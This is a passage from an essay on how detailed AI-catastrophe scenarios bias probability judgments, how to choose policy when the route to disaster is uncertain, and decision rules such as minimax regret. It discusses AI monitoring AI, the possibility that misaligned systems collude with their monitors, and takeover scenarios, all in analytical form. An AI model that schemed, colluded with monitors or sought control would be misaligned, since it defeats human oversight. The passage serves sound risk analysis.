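Barak still thinks the *AI 2027* story is unlikely. It requires systems that secretly work together towards their own goals, and he argues that current systems fail in a more limited way. They may cheat at a task or misunderstand it, but the failure usually relates to the task. If this remains true, one AI can monitor another without the two conspiring. Barak admits that more capable systems could start to scheme, but expects people would see warning signs. He can make this argument because the story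 specifies how the systems fail, whereas the claim that AI might somehow cause a catastrophe includes no mechanism to compare with the evidence.

Barak guesses that if things did go wrong, it would be through the least specific possibility on his list. He calls it a "hot mess", in which many causes combine and nobody can point to a single decisive event. This would be hard to turn into a story because it has no villain or turning point, so readers who know the danger only from stories may underestimate it.

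### Why an added cause makes an event seem likelier

Marcus likens readers of *AI 2027* to participants in an experiment from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants read that Linda was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and that she had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85% chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

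Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman tried the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Even then, 57% made the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge how probable a description is by how well it fits Linda. An added detail can improve the fit even though it can never raise the probability.

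Added detail can mislead professional forecasters too. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 of them at a conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. Adding the invasion as a cause more than tripled the average estimate (a geometric mean), from 0.14% to 0.47%.

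None of these forecasters contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. The group that read about Poland may even have learned something, since an invasion is a good reason to expect a break in relations and the other group may not have thought of it. But a forecaster who saw both versions would be wrong to give the longer claim 0.47% and leave the shorter one at 0.14%. Similarly, *AI 2027* may give readers good reason to worry more than they did before, but they should be more confident that AI will take control somehow than that it will do so as the scenario describes.

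Rewording the question can make this mistake less common. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the combination. When the question was how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made the mistake. People who write AI scenarios could likewise ask readers to imagine 1,000 possible futures and say how many contain a takeover, and how many of those begin with a theft by China.

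### Why a list of routes raises estimates

Listing more ways for something to happen changes people's estimates of how likely it is, even though its probability stays the same. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in *Fault Trees* (1978). They gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, with six branches for specific causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. People estimated the share of failures that belonged to each branch and gave the seventh an average of 7.8%.

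Other participants received a diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. These causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. In another version, which left out the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, that share should have been 61.1% but was 22.7%. Experienced mechanics also failed to allow fully for what was missing. When the researchers split one branch into two, people gave the two halves a larger combined share than they had given the whole.

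Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people attach a probability to a description of an event, not to the event itself. Each description has some degree of support, s, which reflects how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

Breaking a description into parts usually makes people judge it more likely, because it reminds them of possibilities they had forgotten and makes the ones they remembered more vivid. In one study, Stanford students put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58%, but their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

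The theory implies that either side of a debate about AI can move people's estimates by listing possibilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader gives "disaster" a support of 2 and "survival" a support of 8, and so puts the risk at 2/10, or 20%. A writer describes three routes to disaster with a support of 1.5 each. The total support for disaster rises to 4.5, and the reader's estimate of the risk rises to 4.5/12.5, or 36%. If the writer had instead described four ways to survive with a support of 4 each, the estimate would have fallen to 2/18, or 11%. With both lists, it would be 4.5/20.5, or 22%.

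Such a change is sometimes justified. The people who saw the shorter diagrams of the car had forgotten important causes, and a full list would have improved their estimates. A reader who has never thought about gradual loss of control may also need to hear about it. But part of the increase after reading a list of routes comes from the list's form, and a reader can check for this by making an equally detailed list of ways things could go well.

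### Which arguments move people

These experiments suggest that adding detail can make a claim seem more credible while making it less likely to be true. Lifland says a danger feels more real to people in a scenario than in an abstract argument, and *AI 2027* drew almost a million visitors within weeks. But a reader who checks each step has more to reject in a long story than in a short claim. Marcus, for example, treats the technical advances in *AI 2027* as science fiction and loses confidence in the rest.

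*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three experiments with 10,800 people. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about present harms, which remained the much greater worry. The study compared headlines on different topics, so it can't show whether a detailed account of a catastrophe persuades more people than a general warning.

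People with firm opinions are much harder to persuade. In a 2023 project by the Forecasting Research Institute, 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading and debating each other's arguments. The median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Both groups had far more detail than any scenario contains, yet their final medians still differed by a factor of more than 100. A vivid story may mainly affect readers who have not yet considered the question.

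### Assuming details without predicting them

A writer can also use details without claiming that they are likely. In *AI Strategy Nearcasting* (2022), Holden Karnofsky recommends answering strategic questions on the assumption that AI able to transform the world arrives while the world is still much like today's. In a related essay, he imagines a company called Magma that could soon build such AI with familiar methods, and asks how the company should try to align it. He doesn't claim that such AI will arrive so soon, but the assumption lets him work with institutions and training methods that people already understand. Others can repeat the exercise as the technology changes.

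Adding a detail as an assumption doesn't make an answer less credible, as predicting the detail would. On the ladder of claims, the credence that there will be a catastrophe in which AI systems take control is only 0.1, but it rises to 0.5 on the assumption that there is a catastrophe. Similarly, Karnofsky's advice to Magma needs to be credible only on the assumption that a company like Magma exists. But if powerful AI comes much later or works very differently, good advice for Magma may be useless.

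Climate scientists do something similar with storylines. Theodore Shepherd and colleagues, in *Storylines* (2018), describe a storyline as a physically consistent account of how past events unfolded or how future events plausibly could, and they deliberately give it no probability. For example, scientists can take a storm that once flooded a city and work out what the same weather would do in a warmer climate. They may not know how often such storms will occur, because climate models disagree about regional winds, but they know that air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming. The city can then test its flood defences against the result.

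Climate scientists can use physics to decide which storylines to reject. Nobody has comparably precise laws for the goals of trained AI systems or the decisions of governments, so whether an AI scenario counts as plausible depends much more on its writers' judgement. Readers will supply a probability even if the scenario omits one, and the results from the forecasters in Istanbul suggest that it will often be too high. Writers can counter this by stating their credence in the general claim beside the story, along with their credences in the details they had to invent.

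## What a general claim leaves undecided about action

Someone who believes only that AI could well cause a catastrophe has a reason to want something done about it. A short exchange that followed Clarke's essay on general and specific arguments in October 2021 was about whether such a person also knows what to do. Clarke was writing for longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the distant future. The premises of his highly general example are that AI that transforms the world may plausibly arrive this century and that, if it does, shaping it is probably one of the best ways to improve the long-term future. His specific example describes a particular way for things to go wrong, after which most of the future's value would be lost.

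Clarke thinks the strongest current case for AI risk is fairly general, and he would like newcomers to hear it first. They usually hear an argument about misalignment instead, sometimes about one kind of takeover. He has heard sceptics reject the whole case because experts disagree about which scenarios are plausible, but this disagreement counts only against the specific arguments.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments that the general argument is the most likely to be correct, but objected that people can learn very little from it about how to solve the problem. He compared it to the claim that the climate is in a bad way, probably because of human activity, which suggests no remedy. The more specific claim that greenhouse gases are warming the Earth suggests that people could emit less, remove the gases from the air, or find some other way to cool the planet.

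Clarke answered that writers can give people the strongest reason to care first and discuss what to do later. People who see the details too early may dismiss the whole case for bad reasons.

Shah then imagined a conversation in which Alice, who works on AI safety, tells Bob that AI will have a huge impact on the world. Bob agrees, and starts to worry about AI that discriminates against people of colour and about an arms race in military AI. When he asks how to help, Alice tells him to work on training AI systems from human feedback, so that they don't pursue unintended goals, and he does. Shah thinks Alice has tricked Bob. She defended a claim that is easy to accept and then acted as if she had established a different one. Given what persuaded him, Bob should perhaps be campaigning against military AI.

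The two ended up agreeing that anyone persuaded by a specific argument should work on the problem it describes. They also agreed that a general argument can come first if it does not seem to favour any particular work, and if people then think hard about what would go wrong. Shah had allowed for this from the start, saying that someone who has noticed only that the Earth is warming has a reason to find out why.

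This settles the order of the arguments, but Alice still has to give Bob another one. Suppose Bob has a credence of 0.3 that AI will cause a catastrophe, and thinks a tenth of that risk comes from unintended goals. His credence in the catastrophe that Alice wants to prevent is then 0.03, and she can't count the other 0.27 toward it. Another commenter doubted that anyone could yet make highly specific arguments with much confidence. If so, a lot of useful work has to wait until somebody learns which part of the problem is most urgent.

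### Importance and influence

Clarke's general argument claims that AI will matter, but it also assumes that people can shape AI for the better. Garfinkel had pointed out in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018) that a technology's importance does not show that people can do this. Electricity, steel and the steam engine transformed the world, yet it is hard to think of anything people could have done early in their development to produce a lasting and foreseeably good effect. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well for people today would hardly have known what to do.

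In Garfinkel's view, longtermists need to find leverage, meaning something that could go either way and whose result will last. This takes a more specific claim, and he considers three. Competition over AI might lead to war between great powers, but even a fairly large war might make little difference to the distant future. Early decisions about AI might become permanent, but apart from the major religions he finds few choices that have lasted even for centuries, and it is hard to judge now what will be good in a very different world. Accidents with powerful systems might derail civilisation, but the published arguments relied heavily on thought experiments, such as a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible, that were hard to connect with how researchers really train AI.

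Despite these doubts, Garfinkel was fairly optimistic about work on AI, because it offered at least some plausible ways to affect the distant future and fewer than a hundred people were working on it with that aim. The second reason is weaker now, because many more people do this work.

His standard is also very demanding, and people who care mainly about those alive now can drop the requirement that the effect last. Making the early cotton mills less dangerous would have been worthwhile in 1780 even if nobody today could notice the difference. But a reformer would still have needed to know what was injuring the workers.

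### Control against distribution

People who can influence AI may still push it in the wrong direction. On his blog Windows on Theory, Barak observes that a measure against one bad scenario can make another worse, and that this is especially clear in the choice between controlling AI and distributing it. More control means, for example, letting only governments and trusted parties use the most capable models, or restricting open models and information about research. More distribution means giving many people access and making governments and AI companies disclose how they use AI.

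The best mix of restricting access to AI and strengthening defences depends on the route to disaster. Barak expects AI to help defenders against cyberattacks more than attackers in the long run, because it makes fixing software cheap and could act as a hospital's round-the-clock security staff. He therefore wants at least as much effort to go into equipping defenders as into blocking attackers. He is less sure about biological weapons, where he sees restrictions on models as a way to buy time for better vaccines, early detection of viruses and screening of DNA orders. But restricting access could also help a few people use AI to take power, so he wants legislatures, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong AI systems too. Barak works at OpenAI, which sells access to such systems, but the conflict between restricting access to slow biological weapons and widening it to prevent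 a power grab does not depend on his preference for wide access.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the United States suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026. Someone who knows only that AI is dangerous cannot tell whether such an order makes the world safer. It keeps capable models away from some possible attackers, but it also narrows the group of people who can use them. In the report's survey, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that rapid AI progress would be followed by at least two more of the ten largest economies becoming authoritarian by 2040.

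Some measures look good on most routes. Barak lists technical safety research, defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and the use of AI by bodies that oversee governments. But even safety research may not be good on every route. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence may take over if it is misaligned, but that if it does what its owners want, it gives them more power than plausibly anyone can be trusted with. Many alignment techniques could therefore make catastrophic misuse more likely. This is a good reason to combine alignment research with oversight of the people who will control the systems, as Barak proposes, but not a reason to prefer systems that nobody can control.

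### How experts spread their credence over routes

If the best policy depends on the route, it would help to know which routes are likely. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, report what researchers in AI safety and governance thought in August 2020. They asked 135 people to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of several causes was. Seventy-five replied. The survey described five scenarios:

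- a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world;
- many systems that training has accidentally taught to seek influence fail catastrophically;
- systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence over the future;
- developments in AI contribute to a devastating war between humans;
- somebody deliberately misuses AI outside such a war.

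The median probability for each was between 10% and 12.5%, and "other scenarios" got 20%. The median respondent gave the three scenarios about misaligned AI a total of 50%.

Respondents disagreed a lot despite these similar medians. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Their confidence in their answers was also low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die).

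Most respondents (69%) had become less worried about the single hostile system since their first year in the field. Garfinkel had warned that "justification drift", in which people stay interested in AI while their reasons keep changing, may be a sign of motivated reasoning. Clarke and his co-authors suggest a more innocent explanation, that respondents had come to think another disaster would happen first. Someone who started from a general argument can change their mind about the route to disaster without being inconsistent. But if their work stays exactly the same, they should be able to explain why it also suits the new route.

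In the LessWrong discussion of the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, one reader objected that its definition of an AI catastrophe combined using too much AI with using too little. The definition seemed to include a nuclear war that an aligned AI would have prevented if someone had built it in time. The reader argued that no one could use an overall probability for such a mixture to decide whether to shut down AI research or put more money into it. The reply was that the survey was only about what might go wrong, not what to do about it.

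*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) noted a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible. Newer figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts three times in late 2025 and let them revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would lead to a catastrophe within five years, with and without practical, cost-effective countermeasures.

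| Risk | Current practices continue | With countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than an existential catastrophe. The routes overlap, so the figures can't be added to give a total. Their order is also uncertain, because the 95% intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9–26.4%) and centralisation of power (12.1–24.8%) overlap. When the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, no risk appeared on more than 27% of their lists.

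The table is also hard to use for choosing between control and distribution. Its highest figure is for "dangerous capabilities", which covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and malfunctions, and these may call for opposite policies. Saeri and colleagues left the countermeasures unspecified and did not ask which ones would work.

Language models give much more similar answers than experts do. When Kauk asked 241 models in November 2026 for the most likely main cause of an existential catastrophe, 88% of the answers named loss of control over AI, and almost none named malicious use. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect the models' training data and their developers' choices. The similarity of the answers is therefore a poor reason to neglect the other routes to catastrophe.

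### A choice between three policies

We can work out how much the route matters for a particular decision. Suppose a government knows that it faces either misaligned AI or a group of people who will use AI to seize power. It can restrict access to powerful AI, widen it, or leave it unchanged and monitor how people and AI systems behave. The scores below are invented, and doing nothing scores 0.

| Policy | If the danger is misaligned AI | If the danger is a human seizure of power |
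|---|---|---|
| Restrict access | 6 | −5 |
| Spread access | −5 | 6 |
| Monitor | 3 | 3 |

Let m be the chance that the danger is misaligned AI. The expected scores are

restricting: 6m − 5(1 − m) = 11m − 5

spreading: −5m + 6(1 − m) = 6 − 11m

monitoring: 3.

Restricting beats monitoring if 11m − 5 is greater than 3, which means m is above 8/11, or about 0.73. Spreading beats monitoring if m is below 3/11, or about 0.27. Monitoring is best between these values. A government unsure whether m is 0.3 or 0.7 therefore doesn't need to settle which is right, because it would choose monitoring at either figure.

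A general claim can still show that the government should act. Suppose the government gives the danger a probability of d, and that if there is no danger, each policy wastes a little money and scores −0.1. The expected score of monitoring is then 3d − 0.1(1 − d), which is better than doing nothing as long as d is above about 3%. An argument that establishes a 5% risk is therefore enough to justify monitoring, even if it doesn't identify the route. But no value of d can help the government choose between restricting and spreading, because raising the risk from 5% to 50% makes action more urgent without changing the order of the three policies.

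Conversely, news can change the best policy while barely changing the total risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the risks may be anti-correlated, so learning that a takeover by misaligned AI is unrealistic could make catastrophic misuse more probable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that powerful AI has a 40% chance of being misaligned, and a 25% chance of taking over if it is. If it is aligned, there is a 20% chance that some group uses it to seize power. The risk of AI takeover is then 0.4 × 0.25 = 10% and the risk of misuse is 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%, or 22% in total, and m is 10/22, or about 0.45. If researchers then show that the AI will certainly be aligned, the total falls only to 20%, but m falls to zero, and the government should switch from monitoring to spreading access.

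Averaging experts' opinions can hide such differences. If half of a government's advisers put m at 0.9 and the other half put it at 0.1, the average is 0.5, where monitoring scores best, even though no adviser thinks monitoring is best. Each expects a score of 4.9 from their own favourite, 3 from monitoring and −3.9 from the policy that the other half prefers. Monitoring may be a sensible compromise, but the advisers could do better by finding out who is right.

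### What it is worth to know the route

At m = 0.5 the government's best policy is monitoring, with a score of 3. If it could learn the route before choosing, it would restrict access in one case and spread access in the other, scoring 6 either way. Knowing the route is therefore worth 6 − 3 = 3, as much as the benefit of monitoring. At m = 0.9 it is worth only 1.1, because the government would restrict access even without knowing the route and expect a score of 4.9.

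Research rarely reveals the route with certainty. Suppose a study gives the right answer 70% of the time, whichever danger is real. Starting from 0.5, its result moves m to 0.7 or 0.3. The government has learned something about the route, but it will monitor in either case, so the study is worth nothing for this decision. *Value-of-Information* states that information has no value to people who will not change their decision. A study that is right 80% of the time moves m to 0.8 or 0.2 and raises the expected score to 3.8, so it is worth 0.8.

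By Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure of information, learning the route when m = 0.5 provides one bit, and learning in which of 32 equally likely months the danger will begin provides five. If none of the scores depends on the month, those five bits are worth nothing to the person deciding, while the one bit about the route is worth 3. A detailed scenario can therefore contain a lot of information that doesn't help with a decision, because information helps only if it changes which option is best.

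Which content of a claim matters to the decision depends on the available policies. If monitoring were not an option, the government at m = 0.5 could expect only 0.5 from either remaining policy, and knowing the route would be worth 5.5 instead of 3. A policy that works fairly well on every route reduces the need for specific claims.

But the claim that a policy works on every route is a specific claim. Barak's case for using AI to monitor AI assumes that the systems will not collude. Suppose there is a probability k that misaligned systems would collude with the AI that monitors them, and that monitoring scores −5 if they do. At m = 0.5 the expected score of monitoring becomes 3 − 4k, so it remains the best policy only while k is below 0.625. The government can ignore a dispute about whether k is 0.1 or 0.4, because monitoring is the best policy at both values, but it needs to resolve a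 dispute about whether k is 0.4 or 0.8.

These calculations require the government to put a figure on m. If it can say only that m is between 0.2 and 0.8, each of the three policies is best for some value in that range. The usual advice to gather free evidence first is also less secure. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that people who maximise expected value never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before they choose. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under several plausible theories of how people with imprecise credences should decide, his theorem does not extend to them. A government that can give only a range for m may prefer a rule that needs no probabilities, such as minimax regret.

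## Choosing policies when only a weak claim is secure

A government may be able to give only a range for m, the chance that the danger is misaligned AI and not a human seizure of power. Economists often face the same problem, because their data seldom support a single estimate of what a policy will do. The economist Charles Manski has worked for more than thirty years on what people can conclude in such cases and how they can act on it.

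### Ranges instead of single estimates

Manski starts from the principle that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. This law agrees with the rule behind the ladder of claims when one set of assumptions entails another. Manski uses credibility as a ranking without numbers and does not try to define it. He notes that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "credible" as "believable" and "believable" as "credible".

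His simplest application is to missing data. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency asks for the safety-test results of every AI model on sale and receives 80% of them. Of the models with results, 60% passed. If x is the share of the other models that passed, the overall pass rate is

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × x = 0.48 + 0.2x.

Since x must lie between 0 and 1, the pass rate lies between 48% and 68%. The range is 20 percentage points wide because 20% of the results are missing. Waiting for more models to go on sale would not narrow it if companies kept withholding a fifth of their results. Only the missing results, or assumptions about the models they belong to, can narrow the range.

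| Assumption about the missing models | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 48–68% |
| They passed no more often than the others | 48–60% |
| They passed exactly as often as the others | 60% |

Economists call a quantity partially identified when data and assumptions narrow it to a range rather than a single value. The assumption in the last row is common in social science, but Manski thinks it is rarely credible outside well-run randomised experiments. It would be especially doubtful here because companies have an obvious reason to hold back bad results, which also makes the middle assumption fairly believable.

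Whether the widest range is good enough depends on the decision. If the agency will step in whenever fewer than 70% of models pass, it already knows it should. If it will step in only when fewer than half pass, it can't tell whether it should, even under the middle assumption.

Several weak claims can also combine into an informative one. In another of Manski's examples, data on the patients of three doctors show that the chance of survival is 40–70% for the first doctor's patients, 20–60% for the second's and 50–100% for the third's. If the chance is the same for all three groups, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. The first doctor's range is the narrowest, but the result would be the same without it. Dung similarly advises taking a lower bound on AI risk from routes to disaster and an upper bound from survival stories.

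### Incredible certitude

Many researchers dislike ranges and report exact figures that depend on assumptions nobody has good reason to believe. Manski (2018) calls this incredible certitude. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, he gives the example of the Congressional Budget Office, which predicts how proposed laws will affect the US budget. In 2010 it predicted that President Obama's health care reform would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The true effect depended on how employers, insurers and patients would respond, but the office gave no range. In 2017 it warned of uncertainty in its estimate for a bill to undo part of the reform, but again gave a single figure, $337 billion. Manski suggests publishing a low and a high estimate for each bill.

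He considers several defences of the practice. One is that the public can't cope with uncertainty, but he finds that people vary a great deal in how well they cope with it. Another is that treating one forecast as true saves effort and gives everyone a common basis for decisions. This is a real benefit, but the decisions may be bad if the forecast is wrong.

A single figure for the chance of doom also leaves out how uncertain the estimate is. Carlsmith gave a wide range along with his 5%, but readers who repeat only the 5% omit the range.

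But reporting ranges doesn't settle the debate about AI. A range wide enough to include both Grilo's one in ten million and the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude almost nothing. When credible assumptions leave a wide range, Manski advises admitting that no stronger conclusion is available. Someone who wants a narrower range has to argue that some of these estimates rest on bad assumptions.

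### Acting without accepting one theory

Manski argues that when several credible theories fit the evidence, a decision-maker doesn't have to choose one, and can instead look for a policy that does reasonably well whichever is true. Scientists often choose the simplest theory, but Manski knows of no good reason to think that simpler theories are more likely to be true, or that choosing one leads to better decisions. He says that philosophers of science have not recognised the alternative he proposes, which is unfair to Jeffrey, who argued in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all. But Jeffrey's decision-makers needed probabilities, and Manski offers a method for people who have none they can defend.

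The method uses regret, which is the gap between a policy's score in a given situation and the best score any available policy would achieve there. The minimax-regret rule is to choose the policy whose greatest regret is smallest. The rule gives these results for the government that can restrict access to powerful AI, spread it or monitor its use.

| Policy | Regret if the danger is misaligned AI | Regret if it is a human seizure of power | Greatest regret |
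|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Spread access | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Monitor | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the danger is a human seizure of power, for example, restricting access scores −5 and spreading it would have scored 6, so the regret is 11. Monitoring has the smallest maximum regret, so the rule selects it, although it is not the best policy in either situation. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, finds the rule attractive because a policy with a small maximum regret is never far from the best one, whatever the truth is, though he calls such a choice reasonable rather than optimal.

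People sometimes confuse minimax regret with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose treatment A cures between 40% and 70% of patients and treatment B between 30% and 90%. Maximin favours A, because 40% is better than 30%. Minimax regret favours B, because choosing A could make the cure rate up to 50 percentage points lower than it would have been with B (90 − 40), while choosing B could make it at most 40 points lower than with A (70 − 30).

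A health service can do better still by giving B to five-ninths of its patients and A to the rest. Its greatest loss is then about 22 points, whichever treatment is worse. Manski compares this to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. The government could try something similar by restricting half the uses of AI and opening up the other half. If the effects averaged, this policy would score 0.5 in both situations. Its greatest regret would be 5.5, which is half that of either pure policy but more than that of monitoring.

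### Many climate models, one climate policy

Climate policy involves a choice of this kind. Cutting emissions slowly costs less now but risks more damage later, and nobody knows exactly how much warming a given quantity of emissions will cause. Several dozen groups run climate models that share their basic physics but differ in which processes they include and how they represent them. Manski reports that comparisons with the past climate have not identified a best model.

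Researchers usually combine the models' results into a single projection, partly because they believe policymakers want one. They also argue that the average of several models' predictions often matches past observations better than the models do on average. Manski replies that this can follow from algebra alone. Suppose two models predict 2 °C and 4 °C of warming, and the true figure is 4 °C. Their squared errors are 4 and 0, which average 2. The average prediction, 3 °C, has a squared error of 1, which is lower than the models' average error but higher than the second model's.

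Manski, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio instead treated each credible climate model as possibly correct. They used an economic model to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming, and applied minimax regret to choose a policy without deciding which climate model was right or how probable each one was.

An AI policymaker could use the same rule but would lack comparable inputs. Climate models estimate the effects of each policy, and decades of measurements help researchers decide which models are credible. The table's scores for restricting and spreading access to AI are invented, and different experts would choose different ones. Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities, but it does require a list of the possibilities and an estimate of how each policy would do in each of them.

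### Two objections to minimax regret

The rule ignores how probable each situation is. If m is 0.9, restricting access has an expected score of 4.9 and monitoring has 3, but the regrets in the table stay the same, so the rule still selects monitoring. Following it would then mean ignoring good evidence about which situation holds.

A decision-maker can partly avoid this by applying the rule to the range of probabilities that the evidence supports, and measuring regret in expected scores. If m could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the greatest regret is 6.6 for restricting or spreading and 0.8 for monitoring, so the rule selects monitoring. If better evidence narrows the range to 0.75–0.9, restricting is the best policy throughout the range, so its regret is zero and the rule selects restricting instead.

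The difficulty remains for possibilities that are improbable but that nobody can rule out. Suppose misaligned systems might collude with the AI that monitors them, in which case monitoring scores −5. The greatest regret of monitoring is then 11, the same as for the other two policies, so all three tie under the rule. They tie whether the chance of collusion is one in two or one in a million. The decision-maker still has to judge whether collusion is credible enough to include on the list, and that is a judgement about its probability.

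The other objection is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which option the rule selects. Suppose someone proposes that the government seize and run every powerful AI system. This would score 20 if the danger is misaligned AI, and −30 if the danger is a human seizure of power, because it would make such a seizure easier.

| Policy | Regret if misaligned AI | Regret if human seizure of power | Greatest regret |
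|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| Spread access | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Monitor | 17 | 3 | 17 |
| Seize all systems | 0 | 36 | 36 |

Seizing the systems comes last, but adding it as an option changes the choice from monitoring to restricting access. This happens because regret compares each policy with the best one available, and the new option raises the best score in one column. Expected scores don't have this problem, since for any given value of m, the comparison between restricting and monitoring is the same with or without a fourth option.

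This matters in politics, where whoever draws up the list of options could steer the result by adding an extreme one. A government that uses the rule should check whether its choice stays the same without the options it would never adopt. If the choice changes, the rule gives no good reason to prefer either policy.

### Confidence, precision and stakes

Anyone who uses a range of probabilities must still decide how wide to make it. A wide range is more credible, but it may not favour any policy. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, in *Climate Change Assessments*, propose choosing the width according to the stakes of the decision. When little is at stake, people can rely on a precise claim that they hold with modest confidence, but high-stakes decisions should rest only on claims held with high confidence, which are usually less precise.

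The proposal builds on the language of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that reviews climate research for the world's governments. The IPCC expresses probability in words with fixed meanings. For example, "likely" means a chance of 66–100%, and "very unlikely" means 0–10%. It also rates its confidence in a finding on a five-step scale from very low to very high, based on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. In its fifth assessment, the IPCC found with medium confidence that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air is very unlikely to cause more than 6 °C of warming.

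Probability and confidence are different. Someone might give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin that has landed heads in about half of 1,000 tosses and to a coin they know nothing about, but they have much more reason to be confident in the estimate for the first coin.

For any body of evidence, greater confidence requires a less precise claim. In an illustration by Bradley and colleagues, experts have medium confidence that the chance of more than 6 °C of warming is below 10%, and high confidence only that it is below 20%. The 20% claim follows from the 10% claim, so it deserves at least as much confidence. The trade-off between strong and weak claims therefore also applies to claims about probabilities.

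Their example of how stakes matter compares a bus passenger without a ticket with a town that is considering a nuclear plant. In both cases there is probably less than a 1% chance of a bad outcome, but the evidence for this figure is thin. That evidence may be good enough for the passenger, who risks a fine, but it is not good enough for the town. Ordinary expected-value reasoning can't explain the difference if the plant's possible harms and benefits are both 100,000 times as large as the passenger's, because multiplying every value by the same amount doesn't change which option has the highest expected value.

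Suppose the government's advisers have medium confidence that m is between 0.75 and 0.9, but high confidence only that it is between 0.4 and 0.95. Under one rule that Bradley and colleagues discuss, a policy is judged by its lowest expected score in the range.

| Range for m | Restrict access | Spread access | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75–0.9 (medium confidence) | 3.25 | −3.9 | 3 |
| 0.4–0.95 (high confidence) | −0.6 | −4.45 | 3 |

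The government could use the narrower range and restrict access in a six-month trial at one agency, but it should use the wider range and monitor if the policy is national and permanent. The higher-stakes decision calls for the milder policy because restricting access depends on the narrower range, which is not secure enough to support a permanent national policy.

Higher stakes can have the opposite effect when the decision is how much to pay for protection. Suppose the risk of a loss is 2–8% with medium confidence and 0.5–20% with high confidence. Someone who plans for the worst figure in the range would pay up to 8% of a small loss to avoid it, if medium confidence is enough for them at those stakes, but up to 20% of a very large loss, if they then require high confidence.

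The proposal also divides the work sensibly between scientists, who report what they can say at each level of confidence, and the people affected or their representatives, who decide how much confidence a decision requires. Bradley and colleagues therefore recommend that the IPCC sometimes answer the same question at more than one level of confidence. Surveys of AI experts could do the same by asking each expert for two ranges, one they think is probably right and one they would be very surprised to find wrong.

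Critics doubt that scientists can supply the probability estimates the method needs, or rank them. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that for most climate variables nobody has worked out the full set of estimates consistent with the evidence, and that there is no principled way to rank them by plausibility. In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) reply that they are not committed to any particular procedure for judging confidence, and that the IPCC used a version of the disputed procedure in its sixth assessment.

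The critics' worry is more serious for AI risk. Two groups of climate scientists might mean different things by "high confidence", but they can at least compare their evidence using the same temperature records. AI researchers have no comparable record of takeovers or near-takeovers. If AI experts gave ranges, a policymaker would learn how sure each expert feels but would still have to judge how far to trust that feeling.

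### Precaution

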